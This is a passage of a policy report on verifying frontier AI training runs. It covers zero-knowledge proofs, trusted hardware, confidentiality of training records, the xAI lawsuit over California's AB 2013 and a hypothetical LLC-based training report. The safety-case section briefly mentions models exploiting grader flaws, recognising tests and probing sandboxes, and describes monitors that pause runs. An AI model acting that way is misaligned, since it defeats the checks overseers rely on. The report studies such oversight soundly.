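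Flawed software can also make a proof unreliable. In the version of zkLLM that Xia and colleagues worked on, the code did not tie the values of the weights to the claim, so a proof still passed after they changed the weights. A regulator relying on such proofs would need experts to examine the code as well as the mathematics.

### A design for frontier pretraining

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that the computational overhead comes from how earlier systems work and isn't inherent in zero-knowledge proofs. In their design, the developer would record hashes throughout a run and prove only the parts an auditor picks.

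Before training, the developer publishes a commitment to the dataset, the starting weights and a specification that lists every operation in a training step. The specification stays private. The auditor then chooses random documents from the dataset, and the developer runs one full training step on them and proves that the step followed the specification. This first proof ties the commitment to a working system.

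During training, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values in each layer at every step, and the developer publishes the hashes in a chain. Since the developer produces all the hashes, it could invent a consistent set for a run that never happened. The auditor therefore installs network taps, devices that copy and hash the traffic between machines. A less demanding version uses network cards that sign their own records, but the auditor must then trust the card's maker.

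Once part of the chain is final, the auditor can challenge any step in it. The developer reloads the weights for that step, repeats the calculation on ordinary GPUs and feeds the intermediate values to a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a program that produces a proof of its own correct execution. The virtual machine does not repeat the whole step. It checks that the values match the earlier hashes, then recalculates 4,605 randomly chosen entries from each of the main matrix products. If 1 per cent of the entries were wrong, the chance of missing them all would be

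0.99^4,605 ≈ 10^−20

The system checks the same floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs performed, whereas earlier systems proved a simplified version that used whole numbers. This makes the proof more faithful to the run, but it works only if the developer can repeat each step exactly.

The developer has to keep the weights long enough to answer a challenge. For a 405-billion-parameter model, copies from the last 100 steps take up 81 TB. To cover the whole run, the developer would either keep the weights from every step or retrain from a saved checkpoint to the step in question.

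The design could also enforce a limit on training compute. The developer commits to a maximum before the run, and each proof updates a running total:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + compute used in step *t*, with F(t) ≤ F_max

A proof would fail if the total went over the limit. Checking the total this way is the most practical use for regulators, because current laws set compute thresholds but rely on developers to calculate their own figures. Hiding extra training would be fairly hard. If a developer secretly used twice the declared data, half the steps would use undeclared documents, and checking seven steps at random would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

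### How reliable are the estimates?

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the design would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B, or $2 million to $10 million on a budget of $100 million. They measured only the largest part of this, the slowdown from making every step exactly repeatable. On a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100s, the slowdown was 1.6 per cent for sequences of 2,048 tokens and 8.2 per cent for 8,192. It grows with sequence length, so the added cost could exceed the estimated range in the later stages of a run like Meta's, where the sequences get much longer. The remaining 0.5 to 1.5 per cent, for hashing, is the team's target for software it has not yet optimised.

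The proofs themselves would add little cost because the auditor would ask for so few. Proving one complete training step would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost about $14,000. For a run of 100,000 steps, the team suggests ten such proofs and about 10,600 smaller ones, for a total of $326,000. These figures depend on an assumed proving speed that the team has not measured.

Baker and colleagues had earlier reported an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive, and would also reveal the model's architecture. The new design keeps the architecture private, apart from the number of layers and the approximate size. Its cost figure of 2 to 10 per cent isn't directly comparable with the earlier estimate, because it covers only the developer's extra work during training. Proving all 100,000 steps at $14,000 each would cost $1.4 billion, or 14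 times as much as the training. If the estimates hold, the design would make each proof far cheaper, and the auditor would save the rest by leaving nearly all the steps unproved. As with replay, isolated false steps would then be hard to find.

The design covers only the pretraining of dense models, and leaves out much of what frontier developers now do:

- With a mixture-of-experts model, the developer would also have to commit to the model's choice of experts for each token and prove that it followed the rules.
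- In reinforcement learning, the developer would have to record the random seeds so that the virtual machine could confirm that the model really wrote the answers it trained on.
- When a run spans several data centres, different organisations may control the links between them, and an auditor may not be able to put a tap on every one.
- Network taps can't see traffic between GPUs inside the same machine, so that part of the calculation has no independent witness.

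Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues regard all of these as extensions to the design. They start with dense pretraining because it is the simplest case and every later version of a model depends on it. That order is sensible for research, but a regulator could not apply the current design to a model like Trinity Large, or use it to check the reinforcement learning that follows any pretraining run.

The team expects a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months if researchers make coordinated progress on 13 open problems. That looks like a best case, given how much is unsettled. The riskiest problem is proving the backward pass, the part of training that calculates gradients, in the arithmetic that GPUs use. Nobody has done this even for a transformer with a million parameters, and failure would mean redesigning the protocol. Faulty hardware is also a problem, because a run of this size might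 contain between 100 and 1,000 errors in which a chip silently changes a bit, and an auditor could not tell one of these from tampering.

### Attestation by hardware

Hardware attestation relies on trust in the chip maker rather than on new mathematics. Many processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The chip hashes the program when it starts and signs the hash with a key that only the chip holds. A verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificate and learns which program ran.

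This could hide almost everything, since the weights and data stay in the protected area and only the signed statement has to leave it. The signature identifies the program but doesn't show that the program does what the developer says. Someone the verifier trusts still has to read the code, and the verifier has to believe that the chip maker built the protection properly and keeps its keys safe.

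Xia and colleagues describe trusted hardware as faster than zero-knowledge proofs, but it still adds overhead. In one system they cite, the developer commits to the values that pass between blocks of a model during fine-tuning, and trusted hardware later reruns a sample of the blocks. Training took 11 to 36 per cent more time or resources across the models tested. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the system stored 179 to 304 GB for every 2,048 training examples. The training overhead is not clearly lower than the 19 per cent that Liu and Sharma measured, though the two teams tested different kinds of training.

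Existing chips also fall short of what frontier training would need. NVIDIA's Confidential Compute feature could in theory provide the missing verification of traffic between GPUs in the same machine, but according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, it currently lacks the necessary interface and is too slow.

Other researchers would build new hardware to verify runs. James Petrie has proposed a component that monitors a chip's memory. He and Onni Aarne have also set out technical options for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, such as adding small verification chips to network cards. The design would be open, so a government would not have to rely on one company's secret product. Openness matters most for a treaty, since a state may not accept the signature of a chip maker based in a rival country. A domestic regulator would have less reason to object to the chip maker's signature.

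Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect custom verification chips to take six to ten years to design, make, certify and install. They think an open design would take longer still, because countries would first have to agree on it. The strongest version of their own alternative also needs hardware that nobody has built, an open, tamper-evident network tap that can hash at least 400 gigabits per second.

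### How the methods compare

| Method | What stays hidden from the verifier | Cost to the developer | What the verifier has to trust | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Training Witnesses* | Data and training procedure, but not the weights | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | A disguised program on the developer's machines | Pretraining, 2.02 billion parameters, two GPUs |
| Zero-knowledge proof of each step (VeriLoRA) | Weights and data | About 1,000 to 11,000 times the plain step | The cryptography and the code | Single LoRA steps, 13 billion parameters |
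| Zero-knowledge proof of a checkpoint's loss (Liang and colleagues) | Weights and data, but not the architecture | About two minutes per 512 tokens, plus the commitment | The cryptography and the code | Separate operations at the scale of a 13-billion-parameter model |
| Sampled zero-knowledge proofs (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | Weights, data and most of the architecture | 2–10% (estimate) | The cryptography, the code and the network taps | No complete test; repeatable training measured at 7 billion parameters |
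| Trusted hardware with sampled checks | Potentially weights and data | 11–36% | The chip maker and the approved program | Fine-tuning, 14 billion parameters |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Depends on the design | Not yet known | The open hardware design and its manufacture | None at the scale of a training run |

Nobody appears to have demonstrated any of these methods on a frontier run. The largest pretraining test used a model about 200 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B and ran on two GPUs, compared with Llama's 16,384. A frontier developer could now commit to its data, settings and checkpoints as training proceeds, and keep the files. It could not make these commitments after the run had finished, but it could prove selected steps later, when better methods exist. Xia and colleagues point out that committing to a computation takes much less work than proving it.

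## What confidential information would training records expose?

Zero-knowledge proofs and attestation may one day let a developer prove facts about a frontier run without showing the records. Until then, outsiders must see some of the records to check a run. Developers worry about exposing them to competitors who want to copy what worked, thieves who want the model itself, and litigants who want evidence, such as a novelist suing over copyright. Records vary greatly in how much they would help these people.

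### Compute totals and token counts

A compute total reveals the least. A rival could use typical chip prices to estimate what the run cost, but could not work out the size of the model, because a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a large one trained on less. The token count removes that ambiguity. The figures for Llama 3.1 405B show how much, using the formula for dense models (compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens):

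| What the rival knows | What the rival can work out |
|---|---|
| Compute of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Many combinations fit, such as 200 billion parameters with 32 trillion tokens, or 800 billion with 8 trillion |
| The same compute and 15.6 trillion tokens | About 406 billion parameters |
| The same compute and a range of 10–20 trillion tokens | Between about 320 and 630 billion parameters |

For a mixture-of-experts model, the calculation gives only the number of parameters active for each token. A thief gains nothing from either number, but a litigant might use a very large token count to challenge a developer's claim that it trained only on a small licensed collection.

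### Loss curves and learning-rate schedules

A loss curve plotted against tokens shows how quickly the model learned. A competitor could compare it with its own curve to judge whether the other company had better data or methods, but only roughly, because loss per token depends on how each developer divides text into tokens. Sudden changes in the curve can show when the developer altered the data. A curve that is still falling steeply at the end suggests longer training would have helped.

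The loss curve reveals almost nothing about individual documents. In one of Marin's batches of 34 million tokens, a 1,000-token article contributes about one part in 34,000 to the average, so a newspaper could not tell from the curve whether its article was in the training data.

Losses recorded separately for each document are much more sensitive, because someone can use them to work out whether a particular document was in the training data (membership inference). In 2022, Yiyong Liu and others did this more accurately by using how a data point's loss changed during training than by using only its final loss. Large language models are harder to attack. In 2024, Michael Duan and others tried several attacks on finished Pythia models, and most did little better than guessing.

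A litigant with losses from successive checkpoints would be better placed to show that a model was trained on their documents. They could look for the brief drop in a document's loss, which Choi and colleagues' memorisation test detects. Such a drop would be weak evidence for one article, but a pattern of drops across a large archive would be stronger.

A learning-rate schedule mainly interests competitors, who could use it to skip some tuning experiments. It can also reveal how long the developer planned to train, since many schedules lower the rate towards the end. Meta and the open projects have already published their schedules, so an ordinary pretraining schedule is probably worth little to competitors. Settings for large reinforcement learning runs may be worth more because developers have published less about them.

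### Structural measurements over time

Hoogland et al. and Urdshals et al. studied what the LLC shows about a model. Neither team measured what a rival could learn from an LLC curve, so any estimate of the risk's size is an inference.

The curve is too small for anyone to reconstruct the model's weights from it, or recover more than a scrap of training text. If a developer reports 192 estimates with three significant digits each, they contain about 240 bytes of information, whereas a checkpoint of Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 GB. But a rival might still see from the curve that the model's structure hardly changed in the last third of the run, and decide to stop its own run earlier. Separate curves for code, medical text and other kinds of data would reveal more about the developer's priorities.

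Measurements tied to safety could also expose a developer to legal liability. Suppose a developer used the trait measurements that Nghiem and colleagues tested, saw its model move towards harmful behaviour, and released it anyway. A competitor would have little use for that record, but it could be central to an injured person's lawsuit.

### Gradients, checkpoints and the full transcript

Ordinary telemetry records only the gradient's size, which is one number per step. The full gradient has a value for every weight and can expose the training data. In 2019, Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han reconstructed training images and text from the gradients of small batches. A frontier pretraining batch mixes so much text that reconstruction should be far harder. Fine-tuning on a few private documents is closer to their experiment.

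A thief who obtains a checkpoint has a working model without paying to train it. An early checkpoint may also be more dangerous than the released model, because the developer may not yet have trained it to refuse harmful requests. Withholding checkpoints doesn't remove every risk, since researchers have inferred a model's characteristics and extracted training data through ordinary customer access, as Goyal and colleagues note.

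A pair of checkpoints reveals more than either one alone. In 2020, Santiago Zanella-Béguelin and others compared language models before and after an update and found that the differences revealed detailed information about the new training text. Auditors need checkpoints that are close together to locate a stage boundary precisely, but the closer the checkpoints are, the less data the model trained on between them, and the easier it is to attribute a change to particular documents.

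The full training transcript would reveal the entire training recipe to a competitor, including the data mixture, code and settings. It would also give a litigant copies of any copyrighted books or personal information in the training data. For reinforcement learning, the transcript also includes the model's answers, which a competitor could use to train an imitation of the model.

### What the law keeps confidential

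The confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the EU's AI Act cover documentation that providers give the AI Office under Articles 53 and 55. Officials and anyone else who helps to apply the Act must protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information. They may request only the data they strictly need, must secure it, and must delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. The deletion rule protects developers, but it could stop the AI Office from keeping a long-term archive of training records to reanalyse as methods improve.

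California's SB 53 lets a large developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must keep the unredacted version for five years and describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. The state's public records law doesn't cover incident reports or the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, so a rival cannot obtain them with a records request.

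New York and Illinois modelled their laws on California's, but each state's wording determines what its agencies can withhold. If a developer sent the same loss curve to all three states, the weakest exemption would limit how well it was protected.

### xAI's case against AB 2013

The main court test of these secrecy claims concerns AB 2013, a California law. Since January 2026, it has required developers to publish a summary of the training data for models released since 2022. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources of the data, the number of data points (which can be a general range), any cleaning, and when the developer first used each dataset, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026).

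xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued in December 2025. It posted a brief disclosure the next day as a precaution, and then asked the court to block enforcement while the case continued. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) is a useful statement of what a developer fears. xAI claims trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes and its methods for cleaning them. A rival that learned the sources could go and acquire whatever it was missing. A rival that learned the cleaning methods could see which data xAI considered most valuable. The company argues that consumers care how well a model performs and that only competitors have the expertise to use these details.

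xAI argued that AB 2013, California's AI data disclosure law, is unconstitutional because it takes the company's property without compensation, compels the company to speak, and is too vague. California replied that the law doesn't require companies to disclose trade secrets, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026).

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March. On the property claim, he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's account too general, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The company had not said that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. On free speech, he thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it was likely to. He also said it "strains credulity"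 to suggest that no consumer could use the information. He decided only that xAI had not justified emergency relief. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that he did not uphold the law as constitutional.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 18 November. The judges appeared sceptical of its case and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports. One of them also pressed California's lawyer on where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. Developers still have to publish their summaries, and the lower court has paused the rest of the case.

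The ruling could reach well beyond training data. xAI wants the judges to apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding free-speech test. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad decision on that basis could also threaten SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. Bernal applied an intermediate test because he saw the summaries as information that helps customers choose a product. A duty to publish LLC curves would be harder to defend on that ground, since few customers could interpret them.

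Requiring confidential reports is probably easier to defend legally than requiring public disclosure. Bernal distinguished between laws that make a company address the public directly and laws that make it report to the government, and treated AB 2013 as a law about addressing the public. The property claim would also be weaker if a law set clear terms in advance. In a 1984 case about pesticide data, which xAI cites, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, but it found a possible taking only for data the company had submitted while the law guaranteed confidentiality.

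### How developers responded to a duty to publish

The AI Act has required public summaries of training data since August 2025. By March 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had found five to assess. Four passed, including those for Apertus and Hugging Face's SmolLM, and the one for Microsoft's Phi failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published nothing in the required form, although some companies had included a paragraph or two about training data in other documents.

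Blankvoort and colleagues conclude that the work is manageable, since small teams have done it well. That is a good answer to complaints about cost but weaker evidence about secrecy, because open developers had already published much of the information and had less to lose. The researchers suspect that the larger companies were taking advantage of the year before the Commission could impose penalties.

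The Commission sent its first binding requests to more than 30 companies in late August 2026. Mondaq says the requests about copyright and training data went to companies that had not published a detailed summary or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

OpenAI and xAI published disclosures for California, which Popular AI describes as lists of broad categories, such as public internet data and material from users. OpenAI also disclosed that it began collecting data around 2018. An artist could not use either disclosure to find out whether a particular drawing was in the training data. The two cases suggest that developers will disclose as little as a law's wording and likely penalty allow, so a law requiring them to report training dynamics would need to specify the level of detail.

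### How much of an independent review should be public?

Developers and outside evaluators had a similar dispute in autumn 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence". But on 5 October both companies were reportedly still seeking strict control over publication, which was hard to reconcile with those statements. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed, according to one person who spoke to Reuters.

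The companies fear that embedded evaluators could take trade secrets to a rival. They have discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. One existing contract that Reuters saw can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. OpenAI says it doesn't seek approval over whole reports, and that evaluators can tell readers when it has made major redactions.

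More than 200 researchers signed a public letter in which evaluators set out their minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The Hugging Face investigation supports her concern. OpenAI's redactions were visible, but METR and Redwood Research also said that they had considered the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in when they decided what to write, edit and redact. They stood by their findings, but a rule about marking redactions wouldn't show readers what an evaluator had decided not to write.

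Critics think companies claim secrecy far too broadly. In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) compare AB 2013 to an ingredient label and point out that food, drug and car makers also fought disclosure rules that later made their products safer. Rashkovich's organisation filed a brief against xAI. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises the argument, from another brief supporting California, that large companies control what the public can learn about how these systems work.

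The developers' case for confidentiality is very strong for checkpoints and good for detailed data mixtures. It is weak for a compute total, and weaker still for a fact that is merely embarrassing. Bernal's objection to xAI's pleadings suggests that a company that wants to withhold something should identify the particular secret and explain how a rival would use it.

### Choosing a safeguard

**Reading rooms** suit the largest and most sensitive records, because the files never leave the developer. US courts already use them. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright case brought by authors, a 2024 order let the authors' lawyers inspect training data on a secured computer with no internet connection. xAI cites the same order as proof that training data is secret. A reading room could also work for checkpoints if it has enough computing power to test them. People could still remember what they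 saw and use it elsewhere. Barring evaluators from working for two developers at once would reduce that risk, but it would also shrink a small pool of experts and make comparisons between companies harder.

Redaction works for written reports when the secret is separate from the finding, but works badly when they are the same, such as when the change in training data that caused a failure is a trade secret. California's requirement that companies justify redactions and keep the original is sensible, especially if a regulator can read the unredacted report and overrule the company.

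**Coarser data** could make loss curves safe to publish. A developer could plot the curve against the percentage of training completed, which hides the token count, and show the change in loss instead of its absolute value. Averaging the loss over many steps is riskier because it can hide the events an auditor most wants to see. If the loss jumps by 1 for 50 steps, the average over 1,000 steps rises by only 0.05. Also publishing the highest loss in each interval would preserve the spike.

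**Disclosure to the regulator alone** keeps detailed curves and schedules from rivals while letting a body with legal powers examine them. Its main weakness is that the public has to trust a small office to understand the records and act on them. The office would also attract thieves if it held records from every major developer, so there is good reason to leave checkpoints on the developer's premises.

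None of these safeguards fully protects records in lawsuits. A court can order a developer to hand over its records even if the regulator keeps them confidential. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company never to take a structural measurement that could later look like an ignored warning. Legislators could limit how measurements made for a regulator can be used in court, but that would take evidence away from people the model had harmed. Requiring these measurements would at least stop companies from skipping them to avoid creating evidence.

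## What would a usable report of training dynamics contain?

No law or industry standard defines a report of training dynamics, and no developer appears to have filed one with a regulator, so the example below is hypothetical. A developer pretrains a model for one million steps and reports how the model's LLC changed, and an auditor checks the report on the developer's premises.

### A report on a million-step run

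The two sides would go through four steps:

1. Before training, the developer commits to its measurement settings, the text it will use for the estimates and its rule for declaring a stage boundary.
2. During training, it saves a checkpoint every 50,000 steps, 20 in all, and sends the auditor each one's hash the same day.
3. After the run, it estimates the LLC at all 20 checkpoints and submits the results, with any boundaries that follow from its rule.
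4. The auditor draws random seeds, picks five checkpoints and estimates the LLC again with the committed settings.

The finished report would be short. It would list the settings, the hashes and the estimates, with the spread between sampling chains at each checkpoint. It would also need a log of restarts and of changes to the data, batch size or learning rate. For each boundary, the developer would add the results of behavioural tests on the checkpoints just before and after it.

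With four chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint, the developer's estimates take

4 × 200 × 20 = 16,000 steps

or 1.6 per cent of the run. This assumes that each sampling step uses the same batch size as a training step. The cost per step should then be roughly equal, because both kinds of step calculate a gradient for every weight. The auditor's five checkpoints add another 0.4 per cent. For a run that took as many chip-hours as Llama 3.1 405B, the developer would need about 493,000 chip-hours and the auditor about 123,000, or five days on 1,000 chips.

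The compute needed depends heavily on the sampling settings. Using 20 chains, as Hoogland and colleagues did for their language model, would raise it from 1.6 to 8 per cent of the training run's compute. Using ten chains of 5,000 steps, as they did for their regression model, would take a million steps, as many as the training run itself. Sampling with 100 sequences per batch, instead of the 8,192 that Marin trained on, would reduce the 1.6 per cent to about 0.02 per cent, but it's unclear whether such small batches would give stable estimates for a frontier model.

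### What the developer has to fix in advance

| Choice | Example of a commitment | How a later choice could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Sampler settings | Step size, nβ, γ, batch size, four chains of 200 steps | A stronger pull towards the checkpoint lowers the estimates and can flatten the curve |
| Data sample | A hashed collection of general text and code | An estimate made on news articles might miss a change in how the model handles code |
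| Checkpoint spacing | One every 50,000 steps | Wider spacing can skip a plateau |
| Boundary rule | The time scale, the smoothing and the slope that counts as flat | A stricter limit can remove a boundary, and a looser one can add it |

The effect of γ, the strength of the pull, is easy to calculate for a simple bowl-shaped loss. Each weight should contribute ½ to the LLC, but the estimator gives

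½ × h / (h + γ)

where h is the steepness of the bowl in that direction multiplied by nβ. If h is 100, the contribution is 0.25 when γ is 100 and 0.17 when γ is 200, the two values that Hoogland and colleagues give for the same model. Because the pull affects shallow directions more than steep ones, it can also change the shape of the curve, so a developer could pick a γ that made the run look uneventful.

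The boundary rule offers similar freedom. Suppose the middle of the run gives these estimates:

| Step | 400,000 | 450,000 | 500,000 | 550,000 | 600,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated LLC | 100 | 110 | 113 | 114 | 122 |

The slope between 500,000 and 550,000 steps, measured against the logarithm of training time, is 1 / ln(1.1), or about 10.5. There is a boundary there if any slope below 15 counts as flat, but not if the limit is 10. If the developer had saved a checkpoint only every 100,000 steps, the slopes would be about 58 and 49, and the plateau would not show up under either limit.

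Evenly spaced checkpoints can miss early stages. Every stage boundary in Hoogland's language model came within the first 17,000 steps, well before a first checkpoint at step 50,000. The developer could instead space its 20 checkpoints by a constant ratio from step 1,000 to step 1,000,000, with each about 44 per cent later than the last. But that would leave a gap from about step 695,000 to the end, and dangerous abilities are more likely to appear late in training than early.

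A developer can't always know good settings before the run, since a sampler that works on one model can diverge on another. The developer could tune them on a smaller model first and commit to a dated procedure for changing them. If it changes them, the report should include the curves from both the old and new settings. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should protect their criteria against gaming. An auditor could do so here by repeating a few estimates with values of γ that the developer had not seen in advance. The auditor should give little weight to a boundary that disappears under a modest change in settings.

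### What re-estimation would confirm

If the auditor's estimates agree with the report, the committed checkpoints, text and settings give roughly the reported values. The estimates won't match exactly because different random seeds send the sampler to different nearby weights. Suppose estimates from single chains at one checkpoint have a standard deviation of 4. An average of four chains then has a standard error of 2, and the developer's and auditor's averages will differ by more than 5.5 about one time in 20, even if both are honest. An auditor who checked five checkpoints against that limit would wrongly suspect an honest developer 23 per cent of the time. Widening the tolerance to 7.3 cuts this to about 5 per cent.

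But a tolerance of 7.3 is far too wide to check the plateau in the example, which depends on differences of 1 to 10. A dishonest developer could shift an estimate enough to create or hide the boundary and still pass. Reducing the tolerance to 1 would take about 53 times as many chains, raising the developer's 1.6 per cent to about 85 per cent. Smoothing across neighbouring checkpoints would help somewhat.

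The auditor could catch deliberate changes with much less work by drawing the random seeds after the developer has committed to the checkpoints but before the developer makes its estimates. Both sides would then use the same seeds, so their results should agree closely except for rounding differences between chips. The developer also could not rerun the estimates with different seeds and report the most convenient set. Even with this safeguard, a reported boundary can still be an accident of the sampling.

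The estimates also would not show that the checkpoints came from the declared run. The auditor can compare the last checkpoint with the released model, but the other 19 could be blends like those Choi and colleagues invented. Replaying the 50,000 steps between two checkpoints would take 5 per cent of the run's compute, about three times as much as all the developer's LLC estimates. The memorisation test would take less compute and could serve as a first check that each checkpoint had recently learned from the declared data.

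The developer also has to save the optimizer state with each checkpoint's weights, because the auditor needs both to replay training and verify where the checkpoints came from. Estimating the LLC requires only the weights, which take up about 16 TB for 20 checkpoints of a 405-billion-parameter model. Adding the optimizer state brings the total to about 81 TB.

Structural measurements have another gap that a loss curve doesn't, because a developer could alter the LLC estimate of a saved checkpoint without changing anything the model does. Suppose a model uses two weights, *a* and *b*, only by multiplying them together. Setting both to 1 gives the same predictions as setting one to 10 and the other to 0.1, and the true LLC is ½ either way. But the loss is about 50 times steeper around the unequal pair, so if h is 100 for the equal pair and γ is 100, the estimate rises from 0.25 to 0.49. Transformers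 contain many weights that work this way, for example in their attention heads. Replay might expose the edit, because training from the altered weights would probably not lead to the next checkpoint. How far anyone could distort a large model's curve like this is an open question.

### An existing format for training records

A developer can establish that the files belong to the declared run by having somebody else carry out the training. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that does this and writes an "AI bill of materials", a structured inventory of what went into a model. The user uploads a dataset, a starting model and settings such as the batch size. The platform trains the model in an isolated container and records the software environment, computing resource use, training metrics and logs. It then hashes the files, links them in a signed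 record and issues the inventory in CycloneDX, a machine-readable format that software companies already use. Anyone with the platform's public key can check the signature and compare a file with its recorded hash.

In the team's tests, the platform reliably detected unauthorised changes to every kind of file it recorded, with negligible slowdown. That result covers tampering after the platform has made the record, but a hash can't show that a dataset labelled "licensed books" contains licensed books.

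The guarantee also depends on never letting users run their own code on the platform, since that code might bypass or falsify the recording. The platform therefore accepts only approved workflows, which so far cover classification and regression on tables and images with TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. Vandendriessche and colleagues call it a proof of concept, not intended for production. They suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back a larger version, and that trusted hardware might later let the platform run a wider range of code.

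Frontier developers write their own training software and run it on their own clusters, so they couldn't use the platform as it is. The format would be easier to adopt. A developer could add the hash of each intermediate checkpoint, the sampler settings and the LLC estimates to such an inventory, and regulators in several countries could read the same file. But without the neutral platform, the signature would show only that the developer vouched for its own record.

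### Three uses for the report

An error in the measurement would have different consequences depending on what the report was for.

| Use | If the measurement misses an important change | If it signals a change that doesn't matter |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for extra tests | Scheduled tests may still find it | The developer runs some unnecessary tests |
| Evidence in a safety case | The argument looks stronger than it is | The developer has to investigate and explain |
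| Fixed legal threshold | A dangerous model may escape the rule | A harmless model comes under it |

### Deciding when to run more tests

Developers already test their models during training. The safety policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* typically call for evaluations during training and both before and after deployment. The EU's Code of Practice leaves the exact timing to each developer.

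In the example, a developer that tested its model after every 10 per cent of its compute would test at steps 500,000 and 600,000. The plateau lies between steps 500,000 and 550,000, but the developer can recognise it only at step 600,000, when the curve has started to rise again and the next scheduled test is due anyway. Using the boundary therefore adds only a test of the earlier checkpoint at step 550,000.

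The trigger would be more useful with a sparser schedule. If the developer tested only when its total compute doubled, it would run no tests between steps 500,000 and 1,000,000, and a boundary at step 700,000 could trigger one in that interval. A developer should still compare this with spending the same 1.6 per cent of compute on more behavioural tests, which check for the danger directly.

Regular intervals also prevent disputes about when a test is due. A developer that relied on boundaries alone could choose a strict slope limit and never have to test. It is sensible to combine a fixed schedule with extra tests at boundaries. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that audits in general combine periodic assessments with reviews after major changes.

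OpenAI already uses another internal signal as a trigger during training. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers read the model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a likely breach of a critical security boundary is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The system warns of a particular kind of misbehaviour while the run is still going, but it adds an estimated 20 per cent to the inference compute it monitors. That is a larger share than the 1.6 per cent for the LLC, though of a different total.

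### Evidence in a safety case

Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases to argue that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). A report of training dynamics could be one piece of evidence in such an argument.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed extending the practice from deployment to training. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning (RL) run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents.

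The technical evidence mostly concerns the training environment and the model's behaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main items:

- Staff and AI agents review the training data, and developers adjust the graders to penalise models that exploit flaws in a task.
- Developers track whether the model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress.
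- Graders do not see the model's step-by-step reasoning.
- Security teams attack the sandboxes with checkpoints from frontier runs, to find weaknesses before the model in training does.
- Developers keep the agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite, and a monitoring system can pause a run automatically.

According to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the operational part includes written dissents, the ability to return to an earlier state, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. These accounts include no loss curves or structural measurements. The write-once transcripts are the closest to the record an auditor would need, since they would preserve what the model did during training.

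An LLC report would be hard to fit into this proposal because, as Hoogland and colleagues point out, the theory defines the LLC only for losses that come from a probability model of the data. Next-token prediction qualifies, with some adjustment, but the rewards in RL generally don't. A developer could estimate the LLC of RL checkpoints on ordinary text, but RL has moved those weights away from the ones that best predict that text. The sampler might then find nearby weights with lower loss and return a negative estimate, which is meaningless as a measure of complexity.

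For a pretraining run, the report could support a modest claim, for example that the developer tested the model before and after every large structural change it detected. It couldn't show that no dangerous ability appeared between tests, because an ability can grow without producing such a change. In some early sketches of safety cases, Anthropic suggested that the conclusion should ideally be a limit on the probability of catastrophe, but nobody has a way to derive such a limit from an LLC curve.

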